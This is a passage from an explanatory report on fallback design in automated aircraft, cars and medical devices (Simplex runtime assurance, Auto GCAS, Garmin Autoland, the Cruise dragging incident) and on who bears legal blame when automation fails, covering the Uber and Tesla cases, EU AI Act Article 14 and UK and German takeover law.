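4. The remaining two can reveal another fault but can't outvote it.

Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million. But if 1% of failures affect all three channels at once, the chance of losing them together is 1 in a million, more than 30 times as high. Beyond a certain point, making the channels different helps more than adding copies.

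The Boeing 777 has three control channels, each with three processors from different manufacturers, according to Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It also has two sets of control software. The normal controller is new and complex, while the secondary one uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years (Sha, 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*).

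Even so, spare hardware may not protect against a fault in shared software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a Malaysia Airlines 777 that climbed and dived after a defective program sent its flight computers false speed and acceleration data. When one accelerometer failed, the program had resumed using another that had failed years earlier. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth, so the human fallback worked in this case.

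### Braking and steering after a fault

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup. If the brake booster fails, pressing the pedal much harder still works the brakes, and the driver can still turn the wheels without power assistance. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its brakes and steering must be fail-operational, or able to keep working safely after a fault. In a typical design:

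1. Two control units with separate power supplies can each operate the brakes.
2. The units exchange signals many times a second.
3. If one unit goes silent or fails its self-test, the other takes over.
4. The car now has no spare, so it slows down and ends the trip at a suitable place.

Steering faults leave a driver especially little time to respond. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second loses its steering on a bend with a radius of 500 metres and goes straight on, after t seconds it is about (vt)²/2R from its intended path, which is 0.9 metres after one second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane in less than a second. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in the takeover studies, would by then be nearly seven metres off course. A level 3 car therefore needs a machine fallback for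 its steering too, even though its user is the official fallback.

### Runtime assurance

Spare copies of a system protect against broken parts, but not against a design flaw that every copy shares. Such flaws are a particular concern with machine learning, because engineers often can't verify in advance how a trained model will behave in every situation. Runtime assurance lets them use a trained model as a controller while a simpler system limits what it can do.

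Sha, a computer scientist, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter anything. A checker then confirms that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and it would be even if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

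A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. In Sha's Simplex architecture, a monitor checks instead whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. The architecture has four parts:

- The primary controller does the normal driving or flying, and may be a neural network or a person.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and does a limited job such as braking to a stop.
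- The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the system safe.
- The switch gives control to the backup before that becomes impossible.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes the switching condition as the edge of the "recovery region", the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. Switching only after something has visibly gone wrong would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed yet but can't avoid crashing.

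#### The latest moment to brake

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, can decelerate at a, and has a total delay τ before the brakes take full effect. The monitor must switch to braking no later than when the obstacle is this far away:

d = vτ + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the stopping distance d is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the primary controller can keep driving for another 2.8 seconds. If the monitor switches a tenth of a second later, the car hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h.

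The answer depends heavily on the road surface. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 77 metres to stop and the monitor can wait only 1.2 seconds before braking. A monitor set for a dry road would let the car hit the obstacle at about 51 km/h. One set for a wet road would brake 1.7 seconds too early in dry weather, and drivers might switch it off. Verifying the backup controller therefore guarantees safety only while the assumptions used in the verification hold.

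#### Uses and limits

The primary controller can be a person. Sha describes hospital pumps that let patients press a button to give themselves painkillers. The patient is the component that nobody can verify, and the drug could be lethal, so the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. For example, if each press delivers 1 milligram and the pump then ignores the button for ten minutes, the patient can receive only about 6 milligrams an hour, however often they press.

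Aviation already combines components with different levels of assurance. In another of Sha's examples, flight guidance software certified to Level C steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an architecture for combining such components using runtime assurance. It covers complex functions, including off-the-shelf ones not developed to traditional aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the FAA and Boeing, discuss the reasoning behind the standard's second revision.

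Engineers may also be able to use a backup they have not verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup can keep proposing complete paths to a safe state while a monitor checks each one. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. Engineers must then verify the monitor and its model of the world instead of the backup.

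The monitor also depends on its sensors. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the car's sensors registered the stationary vehicle too late for any switching rule to help. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattacks. They recommend using a simple controller instead if it can do the whole job.

### Reducing performance in steps

A system can sometimes give up some performance or functions and continue to operate safely instead of handing over completely. This is called graceful degradation. For example, using the braking formula and the dry-road figures above, a car that can detect obstacles 150 metres ahead can stop in time from about 142 km/h. If it lost its long-range sensor and could detect them only 60 metres ahead, it would have to slow to about 86 km/h, but it could still drive to a safe place.

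As Bainbridge warned, a system that compensates for a problem can hide it until it can't compensate any more. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat that increases engine power to maintain its speed after seaweed fouls the propeller. The operator sees a normal speed, but the engine has less and less power in reserve. They want such a system to show that it is compensating and how quickly the problem is growing. The operator also has to understand the message, and the pilots of Air France 447 apparently did not understand the name of the degraded mode.

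Closed-loop insulin pumps also degrade in steps. A pump that loses its sensor signal can't simply stop, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. It also can't keep adjusting the dose from old readings. After 20 minutes without a reading, the Omnipod 5 delivers either its own learned rate or the user's preset rate, whichever is lower. This is sensible for a short gap, because slightly too little insulin usually does harm more slowly than too much.

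However, the preset rate may be out of date, and it can't respond to exercise or illness. The fallback may also never trigger if a sensor sends wrong readings instead of none.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters has one of the best-documented records of any machine fallback. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the system takes over if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

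An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot pass out, and Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite research that puts the incapacitation at 28 seconds. In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At that rate, it would have reached sea level within about 19 seconds of starting to fall. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

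#### When it acts

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the F-16 rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Aircraft that climb less well may need more manoeuvres to choose from. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* describes an open version that calculates a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. One common rule for choosing between manoeuvres is to wait until only one would still work, then fly it.

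Hobbs and colleagues list the main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system could kill a pilot if it acted wrongly. If the navigation data failed, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not act if it detects a failure in another system it relies on, and it also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling.

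To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

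#### What the record shows

Before the Air Force began installing the automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014, the test team made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because it is an earlier count. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from collisions with the ground.

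Both organisations helped develop the system, but the saves are still persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive had almost no other way to survive. The published totals don't include false activations or crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Air Force News Agency's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) counts 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, about 1.8 a year. FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* says that Auto GCAS has reduced the F-16 death rate from these crashes to zero. If that is right, the drop is unlikely to be luck, because at the old rate even five years without a death would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Changes in the number of aircraft and how the Air Force flies them could also have reduced the risk.

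### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS gives control back within seconds, but Garmin's Autoland has to complete the flight. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts what it will do, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure.

Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system activated automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that both pilots were conscious and could have taken over, but left the system on. The operator attributed their decision to the mountains, cloud,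 ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots monitored the system and were ready to resume control if it malfunctioned.

The aircraft landed safely near Denver, and nobody needed medical treatment. The system's automatic broadcasts told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but the pilots were conscious. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* found no calls from the crew on recordings of the tower frequency, although another pilot told AIN that he heard someone in an oxygen mask report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency. Controllers cleared the area and expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes after the landing. This was a reasonable precaution, but better communication might have shown them that the crew was not incapacitated.

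The pilots' decision makes sense if taking over meant giving up all automated help. They would have had to fly, navigate and find an airport in bad weather without knowing what had gone wrong. Letting them speak to controllers more easily, or correct the incapacitation message, could have reduced the confusion without interrupting the landing.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, but that this was still its only recorded emergency activation. As with Petrov's decision, one success in one attempt is weak evidence of a success rate, but the flight does show that the complete sequence can work outside a test. It was easier than the emergency the system is mainly meant for, because two pilots were aboard and could have caught a mistake.

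### When the fallback does the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and failed to recognise that she was under the car. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

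The brakes, steering and motor all worked, but the car failed because it chose its minimal risk condition based on a wrong account of what had happened. Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars blocking streets. But pulling over by mistake can kill someone, whereas staying still by mistake usually delays traffic. If the first mistake does 10,000 times as much harm as the second, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000.

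Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. The company estimated that a similar collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by then, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have had to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating crashes in which the sensors lose sight of a pedestrian.

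#### Stopping in a live lane

Stopping in a lane can also be dangerous. In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the man who died was in a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. UN Regulation No. 157 allows a level 3 car to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on if the user doesn't respond. That is better than driving on with no one in control, but other drivers still have to notice the stopped car.

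Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 would fail to avoid a stopped car. Over half an hour, 500 drivers approach it, and the chance of a collision is about 5%. If a crash would be equally severe either way, the car should continue to the hard shoulder if its chance of crashing on the way is below 5%. On a quiet street with slow traffic, stopping immediately could easily be safer. A single rule for every fault and road will sometimes lead to the worse option.

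### Whether pilots may override protections

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system. NLR, which considers the same technology for airliners, notes that pilots are adamant about having final authority.

In their normal mode, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, such as a bank angle of 67 degrees. The Boeing 777 resists as pilots approach its limits, but they can exceed them by using more force. Firm limits let a frightened pilot pull back as hard as possible without stalling, but they depend on correct data. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack readings made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice, injuring at least 110 passengers. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

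An override helps if pilots use it mainly when the system is wrong. Suppose ten of a system's 1,000 activations are false. Pilots cancel eight of the ten, but also cancel 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. If each mistake does equal harm, the override does more harm than good. It would do even more harm in ground-collision avoidance, because a false recovery usually just interrupts the flight, while cancelling a correct one could kill the pilot. Yet pilots may refuse to use a system they can't override.

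Mid-air collision avoidance offers a compromise in which the autopilot can respond, so safety does not depend on pilots reacting quickly, but pilots keep their authority if they can disconnect it. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the international pilots' federation, says pilots should respond within five seconds to a first instruction from TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system, and within two and a half seconds to a stronger or reversed one. On the Airbus A380, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, modelled automatic responses across all aircraft with TCAS and found a benefit if the response began within four seconds.

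### What each kind of fallback needs

The suitable fallback depends on the level of automation, but a system may need different ones for different faults:

| Arrangement | Main fallback | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Driver, without warning | The driver watches the road and expects to have to act |
| Level 3 car | User, after a request | The car gives enough warning and can stop safely if the user doesn't respond |
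| Level 4 car | Machine | The car can reach a suitable minimal risk condition after any single fault |
| Aircraft with a lone or incapacitated pilot | Machine, through to landing | The aircraft can reach a usable runway without help |

A human fallback needs enough warning to understand the situation, not just to take the controls. A level 3 car can give ten seconds' notice before a motorway exit on its map, but not before a tyre bursts. Designers therefore have to separate the limits a car can foresee from sudden faults, and have an automated system handle the sudden faults. The car also has to monitor whether the user is awake and able to respond. Checking that they are looking at the road is not enough, because test-track drivers have hit an obstacle while watching it. Training should include several alarms at once, as happened on the 737 MAX flights.

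A machine fallback needs to be independent of whatever has failed. A second computer gives little protection if it shares the first one's power supply, sensors or faulty software. Sha adds that faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one must always get enough computing time to act before its deadline.

The safe state must also stay reachable throughout the trip. A car that would stop on the hard shoulder in an emergency needs another option before it enters a tunnel that has no shoulder, and an aircraft needs enough fuel to reach a runway where the weather permits a landing. The fallback must also detect when its own information is unreliable. In that case, Auto GCAS does not act and leaves the pilot in control. A driverless car has no pilot, so if it can't determine what happened in a collision, it should stay where it is until someone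 has checked underneath.

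## Legal texts and court cases: who answers for a failure

Engineers choose a fallback in advance. When it fails, courts and prosecutors decide who should be held responsible, and they often start with the person whose job was to take over.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator often takes too much of the blame. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an accident, and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

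One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument measured the water level directly, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off dealing with a recurring blockage. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

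Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Calling someone a moral crumple zone therefore requires comparing their share of the blame with their share of the control. Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from these cases how common the problem is.

An experiment with mock jurors gives some evidence that blame moves in this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call. At first participants could assign fault to the AI, and 36% did. They were then told that an AI can't bear legal fault and had to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how this is calculated, they shifted some of that blame to the AI's user or the victim, not just to the company that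 had deployed the AI. Real jurors discuss a case together and hear from lawyers, so they may divide fault differently.

Restricting what an overseer can do may not shift blame to the developer. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system left participants with six, four, two or one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

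### The prosecution of the Uber operator

Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, over the Tempe crash. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons in her letter.

The original office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She also had to pay restitution, as Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) reports. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages and that the television show was playing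 on a different phone, but no jury decided whether this was true because she pleaded guilty.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call Vasquez a scapegoat and stress that the car warned her only 0.2 seconds before impact. That warning came too late to be useful, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one, and the NTSB thought paying attention would probably have helped. She therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests.

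Uber had even more control. It had removed the second operator, delayed the car's emergency braking and switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. Only Vasquez, the operator, got a criminal record. Chiodo and colleagues say civil liability also fell on her, but Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable for a crash that the driver could easily have prevented. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

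The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee, the driver, admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. He was pressing the accelerator, which had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

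Tesla had earlier and better opportunities to prevent the crash. It wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but its software let drivers use it on this rural road. Over three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. On the final drive, the car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn him about them or brake.

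The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. This seems a reasonable reflection of the evidence, since McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up and Tesla could have made such crashes less likely for many drivers. Tesla's damages were much larger than its share of the fault might suggest:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | About $129 million |
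| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that they had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, but Tesla refused.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

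The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that the victims wanted features that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that such braking could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. This is a good argument about braking, given the trade-off that Ford and Uber also faced, but a weaker one about the other two features, because General Motors had sold both with Super Cruise since 2017.

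Three state attorneys general also want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times "net compensatory damages", according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. If the court applied the same multiple to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the punitive award would already be within the limit.

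In 2023, a California jury found in *Molander v. Tesla* that Autopilot was not responsible for a fatal crash (Fortune, 2023). One verdict is a poor guide to what other juries will do. Many other cases were dismissed or settled before trial.

#### When the driver is the victim

Tesla might have paid nothing if the crash had injured McGee instead of two bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most US states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. Suppose the injury costs $1 million and a jury divides the fault in the same way:

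| Victim | Legal rule | What the manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Each defendant pays only its own share | $330,000 |
| Bystander | Joint and several liability, so either defendant may have to pay everything | Up to $1 million |
| Driver | Damages fall in proportion to the driver's fault | $330,000 |
| Driver | No damages if the driver has more than half of the fault | Nothing |
| Driver | No damages if the driver has any fault | Nothing |

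The manufacturer's design and share of fault are the same in every row. Where the law bars claims from drivers who are mostly at fault, the manufacturer has less financial reason to protect inattentive drivers than to protect the people they might hit.

### What Article 14 requires

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to:

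- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. This makes it harder for a company to meet its obligations by just naming a supervisor. But the students in the life-support experiment showed that being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it.

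Article 14 reaches the sectors covered here unevenly:

| Sector | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Health care | Yes, to AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment, and to emergency triage systems |
| Cars | No. EU vehicle-approval rules must take its requirements into account |
| Aviation | Mostly no. EU aviation rules must take its requirements into account |
| Defence | No. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

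National policy and international law therefore govern European weapons, as Directive 3000.09 governs American ones. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same indirect category as cars. Article 14 would then have little direct effect on the systems discussed here.

The requirement is not yet in force. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states agreed to it in 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

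Article 14 also doesn't determine who compensates a victim. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

### More questions, less clarity about blame

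Chiodo and colleagues argue that making oversight more effective can make it harder to assign responsibility. They model the human as an "oracle", a term from computer science for a component that a program can consult, and distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the system continue or stop it, for example by accepting or rejecting a single route from a navigation program.
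- In endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking from several routes.
- In involved interaction, the program consults the person repeatedly, for example about when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid.

When a program asks a person questions as it works, each question shows something about what the program is doing, which makes the result easier to explain. But the program also builds on each answer, so if the final route is dangerous, it may be hard to tell whether a human answer or a later calculation caused the problem. A single approval at the end makes the person's contribution obvious but leaves the reasoning behind the output unclear.

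Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong because good records can sometimes avoid it. In one Waymo case, the log showed the car's query about whether a school bus had its signals on, the agent's wrong answer and what the car did next. Investigators could also replay a decision with one answer changed. The argument is more convincing when dozens of answers each change the result slightly.

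The trade-off matters for Article 14 because Chiodo and colleagues think "effective" oversight requires more than a chance to stop the system. They recommend involved interaction where possible. For cases where nobody can trace the cause, they point to British asbestos litigation, in which courts held employers liable in proportion to a worker's exposure, even when nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. A similar rule could divide the cost among companies instead of leaving it with the person who gave the final approval.

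### Who is driving during a handover?

Driving law can assign responsibility according to when a failure happened, because a car's records can show when the automation was on and when the driver took over. Britain and Germany do this differently.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer, answerable to regulators for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

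German law has allowed level 3 driving since 2017, but the person who switches on the system remains the driver. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must stay ready to take over without undue delay. They must take over when the car requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended.

The difference matters most when a car fails without requesting a takeover. In Britain the user normally keeps the immunity, but a German driver may be at fault if the problem was obvious, for example because the car had begun to drift out of its lane.

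UN rules mainly cover the vehicle. Under Regulation No. 157, a level 3 car must keep driving during a takeover request and record when the system was on, when it made the request and when the driver took over. These records help courts establish who was in control. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving systems, which centres on the manufacturer's safety case and safety management. Both texts leave liability to national law.

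#### Liability in the takeover interval

Suppose a level 3 car requests a takeover and allows ten seconds for it:

| Situation | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashes after six seconds, before the user responds | The user is still immune | The driver may be at fault if six seconds was an undue delay |
| The user never responds, and the car crashes after 12 seconds | The immunity has ended, even though the car is still driving | The driver is probably at fault, unless something excuses the delay |
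| The user takes over after three seconds and crashes five seconds later | The user is responsible as the driver | The driver is responsible |

The British rule gives users more certainty, because they know how long their immunity lasts. The German rule is more flexible, but a court may have to decide whether six seconds was too long. Six seconds is more than twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies, but the slowest drivers could easily need longer.

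Both rules may be too harsh in the third situation. A driver who takes over in three seconds becomes legally responsible at once. Merat and colleagues found that drivers may need much longer than that to steer stably. A fair court would have to consider what a competent driver could have done just after taking over.

The victim's compensation depends much less on the exact moment. In Britain, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. German law also doubles the maximum compensation, to €10 million for deaths and injuries, if the automation was driving. The takeover interval therefore mostly affects whether the user is prosecuted and which company eventually pays.

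### The clinician's double exposure

Medicine has no comparable handover. A doctor who uses decision-support software is responsible for the decision throughout, and can be liable for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

Courts generally compare a doctor's care with what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided. Following a software recommendation is therefore a weak defence if the treatment was unusual and harmed the patient. But if the doctor rejects a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can use the software's record as evidence that the doctor should have known better.

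Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI, so the best evidence comes from mock jurors. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| AI's role | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
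|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding made the radiologist look considerably worse, while making the same mistake as the AI gave little protection. These were brief written cases, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

The results could encourage doctors to follow AI advice even when they have good reason to doubt it. Jurors see only cases that ended badly. For example, a doctor who dismissed 100 of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts would have been right about 88 times, but only the other 12 could lead to a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Courts could therefore make verdicts fairer by allowing evidence of the software's error rate.

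An earlier experiment tested the opposite mistake. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the choice more reasonable when the doctor had followed AI advice to give the standard dose. Rejecting AI advice to give an unusual dose did not protect the doctor in the same way, even though the doctor then gave standard care.

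Always agreeing with the software doesn't protect a doctor from liability, and neither does always ignoring it. The manufacturer often faces less risk of liability, because US courts usually let companies meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. This changes when the software makes the diagnosis itself. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for its results.
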